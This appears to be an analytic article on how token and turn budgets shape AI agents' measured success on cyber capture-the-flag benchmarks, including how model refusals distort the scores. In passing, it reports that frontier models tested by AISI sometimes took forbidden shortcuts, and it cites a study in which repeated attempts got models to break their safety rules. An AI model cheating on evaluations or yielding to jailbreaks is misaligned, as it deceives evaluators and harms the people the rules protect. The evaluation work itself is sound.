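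In an appendix to the study, Wei and colleagues tested a wider range of limits, from 20 to 80 turns, on InterCode-CTF with agents that got only one attempt. The solve rate stopped rising at 40 turns, even though 42% of attempts had still failed at 20. This is much better evidence of a plateau, because a log-linear curve would rise as much from 40 to 80 turns as from 20 to 40.

The measurement isn't precise enough to rule out a small gain. If Wei and colleagues used their default of 12 runs per task, each point on the curve comes from 432 runs, and chance differences between runs could hide a change of up to about 6 or 7 percentage points between two limits. Their confidence intervals reflect only this variation between runs, because they resampled the runs but kept the same 36 tasks. With different tasks, the plateau might have appeared elsewhere.

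The plateau may also come partly from the scaffold, since the agent tended to repeat itself and long runs could fill its context window.

The other two benchmarks probably offer less information about the curve's shape, because models of this size solve so few of the challenges that the curve mostly reflects how long those particular ones take. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests with 40 turns, a closely related model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, solved 4.7% of NYU CTF Bench (about nine challenges) and 10.0% of Cybench (about four).

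The experiment shows that 10 turns were too few for this agent and that its progress on easy tasks stopped at around 40 turns. It can't show where a stronger model would stop improving, or whether the same model with a better scaffold would stop at the same point on harder challenges.

### Longer runs or more of them

Wei and colleagues also compared the cost of longer runs with the cost of repeated attempts. They set a budget of eight hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU, which they priced at less than $36. This paid for up to 33 attempts at the InterCode-CTF test tasks with 20 turns each, but only 5 with 50 turns each. An attempt with 2.5 times as many turns therefore cost more than six times as much on average. This is close to the increase expected from the growing history, but the comparison is rough because the agent skipped tasks it had already solved.

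Many short attempts may be the better use of money for CTF challenges, which a tester can reset at will. Within the budget, Wei and colleagues raised performance by more than 40% relative to the baseline. The most effective method was to have the model rewrite its own prompt after each failed attempt.

Attackers can't reset some real targets. For example, a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and the attacker then has to continue from there. A longer run can help where repeated attempts can't, so a test that raises only the number of attempts could miss part of the risk.

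### Which evaluations varied the turn limit

Wei and colleagues checked which of seven earlier evaluations had varied the number of attempts or turns. Four of them are described above. The other three are OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the UK and US AI safety institutes' joint report on o1. A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model.

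| Evaluation | Repeated attempts | Turn limits tested |
|---|---|---|
| *InterCode*, 2023 | No | 1 to 10 |
| Shao and colleagues, 2024 | 5 | One limit |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | One limit |
| EnIGMA, 2024 | No | One limit |
| o1 report, 2024 | 10 | 1 to 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, 2025 | 30 | One limit |
| o3 and o4-mini system card, 2025 | 12 | One limit |
| Wei and colleagues, 2025 | 1 to 10 | 10 to 30, and 20 to 80 on InterCode-CTF |

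Five of the seven earlier evaluations used repeated attempts, but only two varied the turn limit. Palisade's comparison of 10 and 30 turns, which isn't among the seven, would make a third. The system cards are the most striking cases, because the two developers gave their models 12 and 30 attempts without testing whether a longer attempt would have worked better.

Wei and colleagues advise evaluators to keep raising both the number of attempts and the turn limit until the solve rate stops improving, and to show that it has. The simplest check is to double the turn limit and see whether the solve rate changes by more than chance would explain, although this can quadruple the number of tokens.

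A turn limit that is high enough for one agent may also be too low for another. Even the fairly weak agent in Wei and colleagues' study was still improving between 20 and 40 turns on high-school-level tasks, while Zhang and colleagues had stopped much stronger models after 15 turns on professional-level tasks.

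## Budgets of 50 million tokens and 1,000 turns

Wei and colleagues' agent stopped improving at about 40 turns. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published tests in which much stronger agents could work for up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns. They solved some tasks only in the longest runs. That summer, McFadyen and colleagues plotted curves for ten models on AISI's challenges, and Kassianik and colleagues tested a range of models on Cybench, whose challenges are public.

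### The joint study by AISI and Irregular

Testers had some reason to keep budgets small. According to AISI, extra budget rarely changed the results of earlier models, which lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long tasks. To find out whether this was still true, AISI and Irregular each tested models from before and during November 2025 on a subset of their private challenges. AISI capped each run at 50 million tokens, 20 times its standard setting, and Irregular capped each run at 1,000 turns.

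The 50-million-token and 1,000-turn caps may allow similar token use. AISI's scaffold used compaction, and Irregular's did something similar. If compaction keeps the history at about 65,000 tokens on average, as in the earlier example, 1,000 turns would use about 65 million tokens.

Solve rates rose substantially with the budget for both older and newer models, but newer models gained more. AISI concludes that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. When the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, agents solved about another 8% of AISI's tasks, which would be about six tasks if the percentage refers to the whole suite.

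This figure is a share of tasks, so it doesn't show how much the solve rate rose. A task can count as solved even if most runs at it failed. McFadyen and colleagues list the study as having ten runs per task. The late tasks would add only 0.8 percentage points to a model's solve rate if one run in ten solved each of them, and 8 points if every run did.

Chance also affects which tasks end up in the 8%. Suppose an agent solves a hard task in one long run out of ten on average. The chance that ten runs all fail is then $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, and the chance that five runs all fail is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. More runs would probably produce some new late solves. They would also remove some tasks from the 8%, because a lucky run might find the flag before 10 million tokens. AISI says that its samples are large enough to show that bigger budgets help but too small to estimate the true success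 rates precisely.

AISI also can't say how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold. In the earlier example, an agent with a 200,000-token context window and no compaction fills the window after 100 turns and about 10 million tokens, so it would have missed every late solve, however capable the model was. But the scaffold can't explain why the newer models gained more than the older ones, because AISI ran both in the same type of scaffold.

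Evaluators also need to check late solves by hand, as AISI does for its published results, because models sometimes take forbidden shortcuts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in the July 2026 tests did so at times.

### What the longer runs cost

At the limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns averaged under $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, with a few hard challenges approaching $100. A reliable curve needs several runs at each of many tasks. At AISI's average cost, five runs at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

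To judge whether a longer run is worth paying for, Irregular proposes a measure called cost per success:

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{total cost of all runs}}{\text{number of successful runs}}.$$

The cost per solve is high with a very small budget because almost every run fails. It falls as the budget grows and more runs succeed. It eventually rises again because most of the agents still working have made a mistake they can't recover from or are pursuing an approach that won't work. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on subsets of their difficult challenges.

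In an invented example, six of ten runs at one hard challenge find the flag, after 6, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 30 million tokens, and the other four never find it. For simplicity, the example measures resource use in tokens.

| Cap per run | Successful runs | Tokens used by all ten runs | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 1 | 60 million | 60 million |
| 12 million | 5 | 105 million | 21 million |
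| 50 million | 6 | 275 million | 46 million |

AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, so that they can measure capability without overspending. Of the three caps in the example, 12 million tokens has the lowest cost per success, but it misses the run that succeeds at 30 million. The lowest cost per success is a good guide to what an attacker on a budget would do, but not to what the agent can do, because the solve rate can keep rising well after the cost per success has started to rise.

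### Ten models on AISI's 71 challenges

McFadyen and colleagues published curves for ten models in June 2026. The six from OpenAI are o3 (the oldest, from April 2025), GPT-5, three Codex models (GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3) and GPT-5.4. The four from Anthropic are Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview (the newest, from April 2026).

Each model ran five times on each challenge, with compaction and a cap of 50 million tokens. Only the last submission in each run counted, but this probably made little difference, since the scaffold notified the agents when a flag was correct and they then had no reason to submit another.

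By the plateau rule, all ten CTF curves were still rising at the cap. The rule is lax, since two late solves in the 500 runs under each feedback condition on SWE-Bench Pro would have been enough for a curve to count as still rising, much as in the CTF data. Even so, several models had reached a plateau on SWE-Bench Pro, where raising the budget from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points on average. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested had reached a plateau. The CTF result is therefore informative, though it is little guide to how steep the curves were. McFadyen and colleagues show each model's CTF solve rate only in a graph.

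AISI reports in *More compute, more capability* that the latest models scored even higher with budgets of 100 million tokens or more, although it doesn't say by how much. The agents therefore hadn't run out of things to try at 50 million tokens, where the curves end.

The average over all 71 challenges understates how much the budget matters on the hard ones. Every model solved 27 of the challenges in at least two of its five runs, and the typical model solved these 27 in all five. This leaves almost no room for improvement on them at large budgets, so most of the gains at those budgets must come from the other 44. If a larger budget raises the overall solve rate by 5 points and all of that comes from those 44, their solve rate rises by about 8 points.

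McFadyen and colleagues drew these curves from data that AISI had already collected, including data from its work on inference scaling and on Mythos Preview, so the curves don't independently confirm the March study. They do cover more models, including several from 2026, and apply one plateau rule to all of them. Irregular's half of the March study is better evidence that the result doesn't depend on AISI's particular challenges, since Irregular used its own.

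### Time horizons at two budgets

AISI also measures the effect of a larger budget by the change in a model's 80% time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that the model solves with 80% probability. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model, and from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the best current models.

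These are large changes, but a moderate change in the solve rate can produce a large change in the time horizon. Suppose a model's solve rate falls by 10 percentage points each time the human completion time doubles. If a larger budget adds 10 points at every task length, the horizon doubles. Going from 2 hours to 14 takes 2.8 doublings, so in this example it would require a gain of about 28 points. That gain is still large, but it is easier to compare with the other results in this section than a sevenfold increase in the horizon is.

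The estimate of 14 hours is also shaky. It lies beyond the longest task in AISI's suite, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. In its earlier work, AISI said that success rates without the cap of 2.5 million tokens were too high for it to calculate a time horizon. The later estimates come from a penalized fit, which discourages extreme values when fitting a curve to the data. Such a fit can produce an estimate even for a model that hardly ever fails, but the estimate then depends partly on the penalty.

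This is one reason AISI keeps the cap of 2.5 million tokens for its standard measurements. The cap makes models comparable over time and leaves enough failures to measure, although AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every run. A larger budget can't raise the solve rate on tasks like these, so the suite would need harder challenges to show any further gain.

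### Mythos Preview's scores by difficulty

AISI's first report on Mythos Preview gives separate scores for its four difficulty levels. The text states the expert score, and The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* gives approximate figures for the other levels.

| Difficulty | Token budget | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 2.5 million | about 95% |
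| Apprentice | 2.5 million | about 85% |
| Practitioner | 50 million | about 93% |
| Expert | 50 million | 73% |

The challenges in this table change along with the budget, so the scores don't isolate the effect of a larger budget. The two scores at 2.5 million tokens average 90%, and the two at 50 million average 83%. The model scored lower with 20 times the tokens almost certainly because the challenges at 50 million tokens are harder.

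The apprentice and practitioner scores mislead in the opposite direction. Mythos Preview scored higher on the harder of these two levels, probably because its budget there was much larger. To measure the effect of the budget, a tester has to compare scores on the same challenges at both caps, as McFadyen and colleagues do in their curves. Their curve for Mythos Preview can't fill in this table's missing scores, however, because it comes from a newer version of the model.

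The report doesn't say how the other 27% of expert runs ended, so the score doesn't show that they needed more tokens. Tasks at a higher difficulty level also aren't always longer. The newer version of Mythos Preview solved all of the longest tasks with 2.5 million tokens, while the earlier version failed some expert tasks with 50 million. The change of version may explain part of that gap, but some expert tasks are probably hard because they require an unusual insight, which extra turns may do little to provide.

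Scores from different AISI reports are also hard to compare. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI later used a suite of 95 tasks, on which Mythos Preview scored 68.6% at the expert level and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. A different selection of tasks could easily explain why Mythos Preview fell about four points from its earlier score. For the same reason, a four-point rise between two reports would be weak evidence that a larger budget had helped.

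### Dollar caps on Cybench

The main evidence from outside AISI and Irregular is the Cybench tests by Kassianik and colleagues, with 117 runs per model. DeepSeek v4 Flash's solve rate was 76.1% under the retrospective cap of $0.80 and 86.4% with the full $2.10.

A rise from $0.80 to $2.10 is about 1.4 doublings, so the model gained a little over 7 points per doubling:

$$\frac{86.4 - 76.1}{\log_2(2.10/0.80)} \approx 7.4.$$

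The 95% interval for the total gain is 4.3 to 17.1 points, or about 3 to 12 points per doubling. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 13.5 points per doubling and GPT-5.5 gained about 1.9. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve because it had already solved 91.5% of its runs within the lower cap. It had solved 94.1% by the end.

Under the $0.80 cap, DeepSeek v4 Flash succeeded in 89 runs at a cost of $0.34 per success. The full runs produced 12 more successes and cost $18.45 more in total, or about $1.54 per extra success. As in the invented example, its cost per success was already rising while its solve rate was still improving.

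Kassianik and colleagues tested a much narrower range of budgets than AISI did. Their higher cap was 2.6 times the lower one, while AISI's 50 million tokens was 20 times its 2.5 million. Their higher cap, $2.10, was about a fifth of the average cost of AISI's long runs, although a dollar buys far more tokens from some models than from others. The experiment shows that the gains from longer runs aren't limited to private challenges, but its budgets were too small to show how far those gains continue.

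Some of the successes that used few tokens may also have come from memorized solutions, since Cybench is public. Kassianik and colleagues checked for memorized answers on their defensive benchmark but report no such check for Cybench. On the defensive benchmark, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points when given the questions without the evidence. If it had also memorized some Cybench solutions, this would help to explain why it solved so many challenges with few tokens and gained so little from the higher cap.

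### How refusals distort the results

Some models refuse to work on hacking tasks, even in a sealed-off test. In Kassianik and colleagues' setup, the first refusal that the scaffold detects ends the run, and the run counts as a failure. The published percentages work out to the following counts for the models with a cap of $2.10:

| Model | Solved | Refused | Failed for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
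| GPT-5.5 | 110 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 101 | 0 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 10 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July run | 89 | 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 | 39 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 106 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 117 | 0 |

The solve rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 provide almost no evidence of their hacking ability. Fable 5 refused every run before using any tools. Sol solved all 11 runs that it didn't refuse, but those may have been unusually easy or quick, so this doesn't mean that it could have solved the other 106. A larger budget would not have helped in any of the refused runs, because the agents stopped with money left. A plot of Sol's solve rate against dollars spent would level off at 9.4%, which could be mistaken for the limit of a weak model's ability.

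All seven of GPT-5.5's failed runs count as refusals, so by this measure a cap above $2.10 would not have raised its solve rate. But in some of those runs the agent may simply have given up. The text detector, which Kassianik and colleagues describe as a heuristic, looks for turns that contain no command and use a phrase of apology, inability or policy, so an agent that said it couldn't find the flag might be counted as refusing.

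Refusals also distort the cost figures, because a run that ends in an immediate refusal costs almost nothing. Sol's 117 runs cost $1.55 in total. Kassianik and colleagues calculate the cost per solved challenge, counting three successful runs as one challenge, and get $0.42 for Sol and $1.16 for GPT-5.5. Sol has the lowest cost in the test by this measure, even though it refused nine out of ten runs.

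Longer runs may also make refusals more likely. Every turn is another chance for the model to refuse or for the provider's filter to block it, and the agent's aim may become clear only once it has found a weakness and starts to exploit it. If so, refusals would prevent more of the slow successes than the quick ones, making the curve flatter than it would be without them. Kassianik and colleagues don't report when in a run the refusals happened, so the size of this effect can't be determined from their results.

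Kassianik and colleagues reran the GPT-5.6 models with the same cap in late July, after OpenAI had verified the account used for the tests. Sol's solve rate rose from 9.4% to 87.2% and Terra's from 65.8% to 85.5%, while Luna's fell from 79.5% to 72.6%. They don't attribute the changes to verification alone, since the provider may have changed other things between the two dates. But even with the cap unchanged, Luna's score fell by almost as much as DeepSeek v4 Flash's rose when its budget was doubled.

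## Whether success rises in step with the logarithm of the budget

AISI concluded from its March 2026 tests that the solve rate rises by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles, a log-linear relationship. This rule may describe the budgets AISI tested reasonably well, but it can't hold at every budget, and several other curves would look much the same over that range.

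To show why budgets matter, AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. These figures are an illustration, but they show what the rule implies. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller one, or about 4.6 doublings, so the gain per doubling is

$$\frac{30 - 5}{\log_2 25} \approx 5.4$$

percentage points, or about 18 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, the model would need about $4 \times 10^{11}$ tokens to solve every task, some 8,000 times the 50-million-token budget. In the other direction, the line reaches zero at about 1 million tokens and would give a negative solve rate below that.

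A solve rate must stay between 0% and 100%, so any curve that covers a wide enough range of budgets has to flatten at both ends. On a logarithmic axis, it usually looks like a stretched S. The log-linear rule can only describe the middle of the S, and the practical question is how wide a range of budgets the middle covers.

On some benchmarks, the log-linear rise ends within the tested range. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. If this means 25 percentage points, a log-linear curve would gain about 7 points between 16 million and 30 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured a gain of 0.3 points over that range on SWE-Bench Pro. Even half the slope would have added more than 3 points, so the log-linear curve clearly fails there.

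Solve rates can flatten for reasons other than the ceiling at 100%. Liu and colleagues measured progress on open-ended problems with Elo ratings, which have no upper limit. Their agents still improved strongly at first and then more slowly, and eventually gained less than they would have from independent fresh samples.

### A spread of token needs

The curve can have a straight stretch even if nothing about the agent is logarithmic. If each task needs a certain minimum number of tokens, and the agent solves it whenever the budget covers that minimum, then the solve rate at a budget of $t$ tokens is the share of tasks that need $t$ tokens or fewer. The curve is therefore the cumulative distribution of the tasks' token needs. AISI gives essentially this explanation for its smooth curves, saying that each larger budget lets the agent solve additional tasks.

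For example, let the base-10 logarithm of the token need follow a normal distribution with mean 6.5 and standard deviation 1. The typical task then needs about 3.2 million tokens, and about two-thirds of tasks need between 320,000 and 32 million. The solve rate is

$$S(t) = \Phi(\log_{10} t - 6.5),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It comes to 31% at 1 million tokens, 69% at 10 million and 93% at 100 million. The first tenfold increase adds 38 points and the second only 24. Successive doublings give a closer view:

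| Budget, in tokens | Solve rate | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30.9% | |
| 2 million | 42.1% | 11.3 points |
| 4 million | 54.1% | 12.0 points |
| 8 million | 65.7% | 11.6 points |
| 16 million | 75.9% | 10.3 points |
| 32 million | 84.3% | 8.3 points |
| 64 million | 90.4% | 6.2 points |

A tester who stopped at 16 million tokens would see the solve rate rise by 10 to 12 points with each of four doublings, and could reasonably call the curve log-linear. But extending a straight line through the results at 1 million and 10 million tokens on the same logarithmic scale would give an impossible solve rate of 107% at 100 million.

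The slope depends on how widely the tasks' needs vary. If the standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the curve would rise half as steeply in the middle, but the nearly straight part would cover twice as many doublings. The slope therefore depends partly on which tasks the test's designers chose. If they added a batch of tasks that all need about 5 million tokens, the curve would become steeper around that budget even if the agent stayed the same.

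*EdgeBench* (2026), a study of agents that learn from real-world environments, suggests a mechanism that might explain why the budgets that CTF challenges require range over several powers of ten. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the number of possibilities an agent has to search, the difficulty it can reach grows with the logarithm of its working time. The study's curve is an S-shaped logistic function of log time, which is hard to distinguish from the normal curve above. The study warns that the fitted slope and midpoint can depend on the mix of tasks and the range of times tested.

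Whether returns diminish also depends on how testers measure success. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, points out in a review of capability metrics that going from 95% to 100% reliability can matter far more than going from 40% to 45%. Testers could instead measure the factor by which the failure rate falls. In the example, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens cuts the failure rate from 69% to 31%, a factor of 2.2, and the next tenfold increase cuts it from 31% to 7%, a factor of 4.6. By this measure, the second increase achieves more, although it adds fewer percentage points to the solve rate.

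### Other curves through the same points

Another simple model gives the agent a constant chance of success per token, $\lambda$, so the solve rate after $t$ tokens is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. In AISI's illustration, a model solves 5% of tasks within 2 million tokens and 30% within 50 million. If every task had the same $\lambda$, that model would fail at 95% of tasks with 2 million tokens, but at only $0.95^{25}$, or 28%, with 50 million. It would therefore solve 72% of tasks with the larger budget, rather than 30%. A single constant chance makes the solve rate rise too suddenly to match a gain of 5 points per doubling over several doublings.

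The model fits much better if we assume that the agent can solve only some of the tasks. If it has about a 9% chance per million tokens of solving each of 30.3% of the tasks, and no chance of solving the rest, the model's curve passes through both of AISI's data points.

A third candidate comes from research on repeated attempts. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 independent answers per problem from language models and measured the share of problems with at least one correct answer. They found that this share often follows

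$$c \approx \exp(a k^b),$$

where $k$ is the number of attempts and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. With both constants negative, the share rises towards 100% without reaching it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that some of their curves fit poorly, most noticeably on a set of formal mathematics problems. The formula is also only an analogy for a single long run, because an agent in one run can build on what it has already learned.

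The following table fits four curves to AISI's two illustrative points and compares them at other budgets:

| Curve | 2 million | 10 million | 50 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | 5% | 17.5% | 30% | 35% | 53% |
| Normally distributed log needs | 5% | 13.9% | 30% | 39% | 70% |
| $\exp(a t^b)$, with tokens $t$ in place of attempts | 5% | 15.0% | 30% | 37% | 60% |
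| Constant chance at 30.3% of tasks | 5% | 18.0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

At 10 million tokens, which is within the tested range, the curves differ by only about 4 percentage points, and the log-linear curve is almost identical to one that is about to stop rising. At 1 billion tokens, the curves range from 30% to 70%.

The two curves are hard to tell apart within the tested range with samples the size of AISI's. For the 355 CTF runs AISI collected per model, the log-linear curve implies about 44 successes between 2 million and 10 million tokens, and the curve with normally distributed needs implies about 32. If five runs at each of three tasks happened to succeed just before 10 million tokens instead of just after, they would add 15 successes, more than the difference of about 12 between the curves.

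Results at larger budgets are more informative. The latest models scored higher with 100 million tokens or more, which is evidence against the last curve in the table, at least for those models. Without exact solve rates, these results don't help to choose among the other three curves. AISI's rule is therefore a reasonable summary of what AISI observed, but a poor basis for predicting the solve rate at ten times the largest tested budget.

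### What repeated runs can add

Even a perfectly measured curve wouldn't show how success depends on tokens within a single task. For example, an agent could have a constant chance of success per token on each of four tasks, with half of all runs succeeding within 1 million tokens on the first, 10 million on the second, 100 million on the third and 1 billion on the fourth. The average solve rate would then be 14% at 1 million tokens, 39% at 10 million, 64% at 100 million and 87% at 1 billion. Each tenfold increase adds between 23 and 25 points, so the curve is almost perfectly log-linear across a thousandfold range, although none of the tasks requires a fixed number of tokens.

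*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and in repeated attempts to get models to break their safety rules with 159 harmful prompts. On each problem, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as it should if each attempt has the same chance of success. The average over all problems improved much more slowly, following a power law, because a few very hard problems stayed unsolved after many attempts. A small version of Llama 3 broke its safety rules on every harmful prompt within the budget. It had no group of very hard cases, and its average didn't follow the power law.

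Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a related result for curves that plot success against human task time. Unless the curve is too steep, it is compatible with both a constant and a rising risk of failure over the course of a task, because variation between tasks can offset the difference. Zhao shows that repeated runs at the same tasks can help distinguish these cases if the runs are independent.

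The same idea applies to token budgets. If every task needs a fixed number of tokens, two runs at the same task with the same budget either both succeed or both fail, so at a budget where the solve rate is 39%, both succeed 39% of the time. In the example with four tasks and constant chances, the solve rate at 10 million tokens is also 39%, but both runs succeed only 31% of the time. AISI could make this comparison because it ran each CTF task five times. However, runs launched together may share technical faults or produce nearly identical text, which would make their results agree too often and make the tasks' token needs seem more precise than they are.

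### Human time and token needs

If longer tasks need more tokens, the range of task lengths in AISI's suite would help to explain the spread of needs. AISI compared human completion times with the tokens that agents used on 78 of its cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. It reports a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. The natural reading is

$$\text{tokens} \propto (\text{human time})^{p}, \qquad p \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0.$$

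A task that takes a person ten times as long would then need between 5 and 10 times as many tokens.

AISI's own examples don't fit this formula. It says that a task of one minute costs an agent thousands of tokens, a task of one hour costs millions, and a week's work runs into billions. Taking each of these steps as a thousandfold increase gives the following exponents:

| Step | Increase in human time | Implied exponent |
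|---|---|---|
| One minute to one hour | 60-fold | 1.7 |
| One hour to a working week of 40 hours | 40-fold | 1.9 |
| One hour to a calendar week of 168 hours | 168-fold | 1.3 |

The examples are rough, but rounding can't easily explain the gap. If the exponent were 1 and a working week took 1 billion tokens, a one-minute task would take about 420,000 tokens, which few people would describe as "thousands."

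AISI doesn't state which variable it regressed on the other. If it predicted human time from tokens, the exponents in the table must be inverted, giving 0.59, 0.53 and 0.74. These are closer to the published range, but only 0.74 falls inside it.

Scatter in the data may account for the rest. When tokens and time are imperfectly correlated, the slope for predicting tokens from time isn't the inverse of the slope for predicting time from tokens. The product of the two slopes is $r^2$, the share of variance explained. If the first slope is 0.85 on logarithmic axes and $r^2$ is 0.5, the second slope is 0.59, and its inverse is 1.7. The same data could therefore give an exponent of 0.85 or 1.7, depending on which variable is predicted. AISI reports significant variation around its trend, so this explanation is plausible, but only the regression itself could confirm it.

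Re-reading the history at every turn is one reason to expect an exponent above 1. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history, and that an agent needs one turn for each minute of human work. A one-minute task then uses 2,000 input tokens and a one-hour task uses 3.7 million, much as AISI describes. The exponent over this range is about 1.8, even though the number of turns grows in proportion to human time. Once compaction holds the history at an average of 65,000 tokens, the exponent falls to about 1, and a task that takes a human a working week uses about 156 million tokens. That is well short of billions, so the example matches only AISI's first step, from a minute to an hour.

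*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found lower exponents in a separate test that counted only generated tokens. It compared the tokens per correct answer with the times of the five fastest human solvers on a public set of mathematical programming problems. Most of the exponents were below 1, including those of the strongest models, which means that tokens grew more slowly than human time. AISI's page leaves the direction unclear. However, the study included only problems that a model could solve fairly reliably, which leaves out those where failed attempts would add most to the tokens per correct answer.

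### The exponent and the time horizon

AISI's time horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens provide another check. For the best current models, the budget grows 20-fold and the horizon 7-fold, from about 2 hours to 14. If the horizon follows a power law in the budget, its exponent is

$$\frac{\ln 7}{\ln 20} \approx 0.65.$$

For the other model in AISI's estimates, the horizon rises sixfold, which gives an exponent of 0.60. Inverting these numbers gives about 1.5 and 1.7 for tokens against human time, in line with AISI's examples but not with the natural reading of its power law:

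| Assumption | Horizon at 50 million tokens, starting from 2 hours |
|---|---|
| Tokens grow as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0 | 40 to 144 hours |
| Human time grows as tokens to the power of 0.7 to 1.0 | 16 to 40 hours |
| AISI's estimate | 14 hours |

The second assumption comes much closer, which supports the idea that AISI's exponent describes human time as a function of tokens. It doesn't prove it, because the horizon depends on more than how many tokens a task needs. An agent may fail at a long task for reasons that no budget can fix. If such failures become more common as tasks get longer, the horizon will grow more slowly than the budget would allow, even if the tokens needed grow no faster than human time.

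Requiring 80% success would slow the horizon's growth only if long tasks needed a larger multiple of their typical token use than short tasks did. If an 80% chance of success always took three times the typical number of tokens, the horizon would be shorter at every budget but would still grow by the same factor each time the budget doubled.

The 14-hour estimate is also an extrapolation beyond AISI's longest task, and a small error in it would change the exponent. The exponent would be 0.54 if the horizon rose from 2 hours to 10, and 0.77 if it rose from 2 hours to 20.

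A single exponent may also be too simple. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty for AI rises almost steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If cyber tasks behave similarly, AISI's comparison of a minute with an hour mixes these two patterns.

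A tester planning for tasks ten times as long would multiply the token budget by 5 to 10 under the natural reading of AISI's power law, but by about 35 to 47 if the exponent implied by the horizons is more accurate.

### The cheapest success

AISI's graph of tokens against human time shows only the fewest tokens any agent used to solve each task. AISI takes the trend in these points as a sign that the work itself requires a minimum number of tokens, since agents wasting tokens on long tasks can't be the only cause. The argument is reasonable, but the lowest token count for a task also depends on how many successes there were to choose from.

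Short tasks usually have many successes, and the hardest long tasks have few. Suppose that token use varies between successful runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. A run one standard deviation above the median would then use 2.5 times as many tokens as the median. Among 55 successes at a short task, the run with the fewest tokens would typically use about 12% of the median. Between two successes at a long task, the run with fewer tokens would typically use about 60%. Comparing these minimums would therefore overstate the long task's token use relative to the short one's almost fivefold. If the long task takes a person 60 times as long as the short one, this raises the exponent by about 0.4.

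Missing data have the opposite effect. An agent that needs 200 million tokens for a task can't solve it in a run capped at 50 million, so the graph either omits the task or shows a success by another agent that used unusually few tokens. Long tasks are therefore more likely to be missing or to seem to need too few tokens, which flattens the trend. Without the number of runs and failures for each task, it isn't clear which effect is larger.

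The human times can have a similar bias. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR calculates a task's length only from the times of people who completed it, and acknowledges that this makes tasks seem shorter than they are. If people fail more often at long tasks, the bias is probably greatest for those tasks, which would narrow the range of human times and make token use seem to grow faster with task length than it does.

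The shortest successful run is the wrong basis for choosing a budget, because a cap just above its length would let that lucky run finish but cut off most of the others.

### Longer tasks and extra spending

A larger budget can raise the solve rate by letting the agent take on longer tasks or spend more on tasks of the same length. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that only extra spending relative to the cost of human labor should count as inference scaling. If an agent uses twice as many tokens on a task that would take a person twice as long, its cost relative to a human's hasn't changed.

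Redwood Research expects an agent's time horizon to grow roughly in proportion to spending at first, then more slowly beyond a task length that depends on the model. It suggests that past that length, in fields where answers are easy to check, an agent might need 8 times the compute to double its horizon. It illustrates its argument with invented data, so AISI's horizons are a useful comparison.

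A budget of 2.5 million tokens at a horizon of 2 hours is 1.25 million tokens per hour of human work. A budget of 50 million tokens at 14 hours is about 3.6 million per hour. The budget grew 20-fold because task length grew 7-fold and tokens per human hour grew 2.9-fold. For AISI's other model, task length grew 6-fold and tokens per human hour grew 3.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, longer tasks account for roughly 60 to 65% of the budget increase, and more tokens per human hour account for the rest.

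By this estimate, doubling the horizon takes about 3 times the tokens. That is more than the doubling expected if token use grew in proportion to human time, but much less than Redwood Research's factor of 8. The comparison is approximate because the budget is a cap, and many successful runs use far less. Re-reading also raises tokens per hour on longer tasks, even if the agent does no more work per hour.

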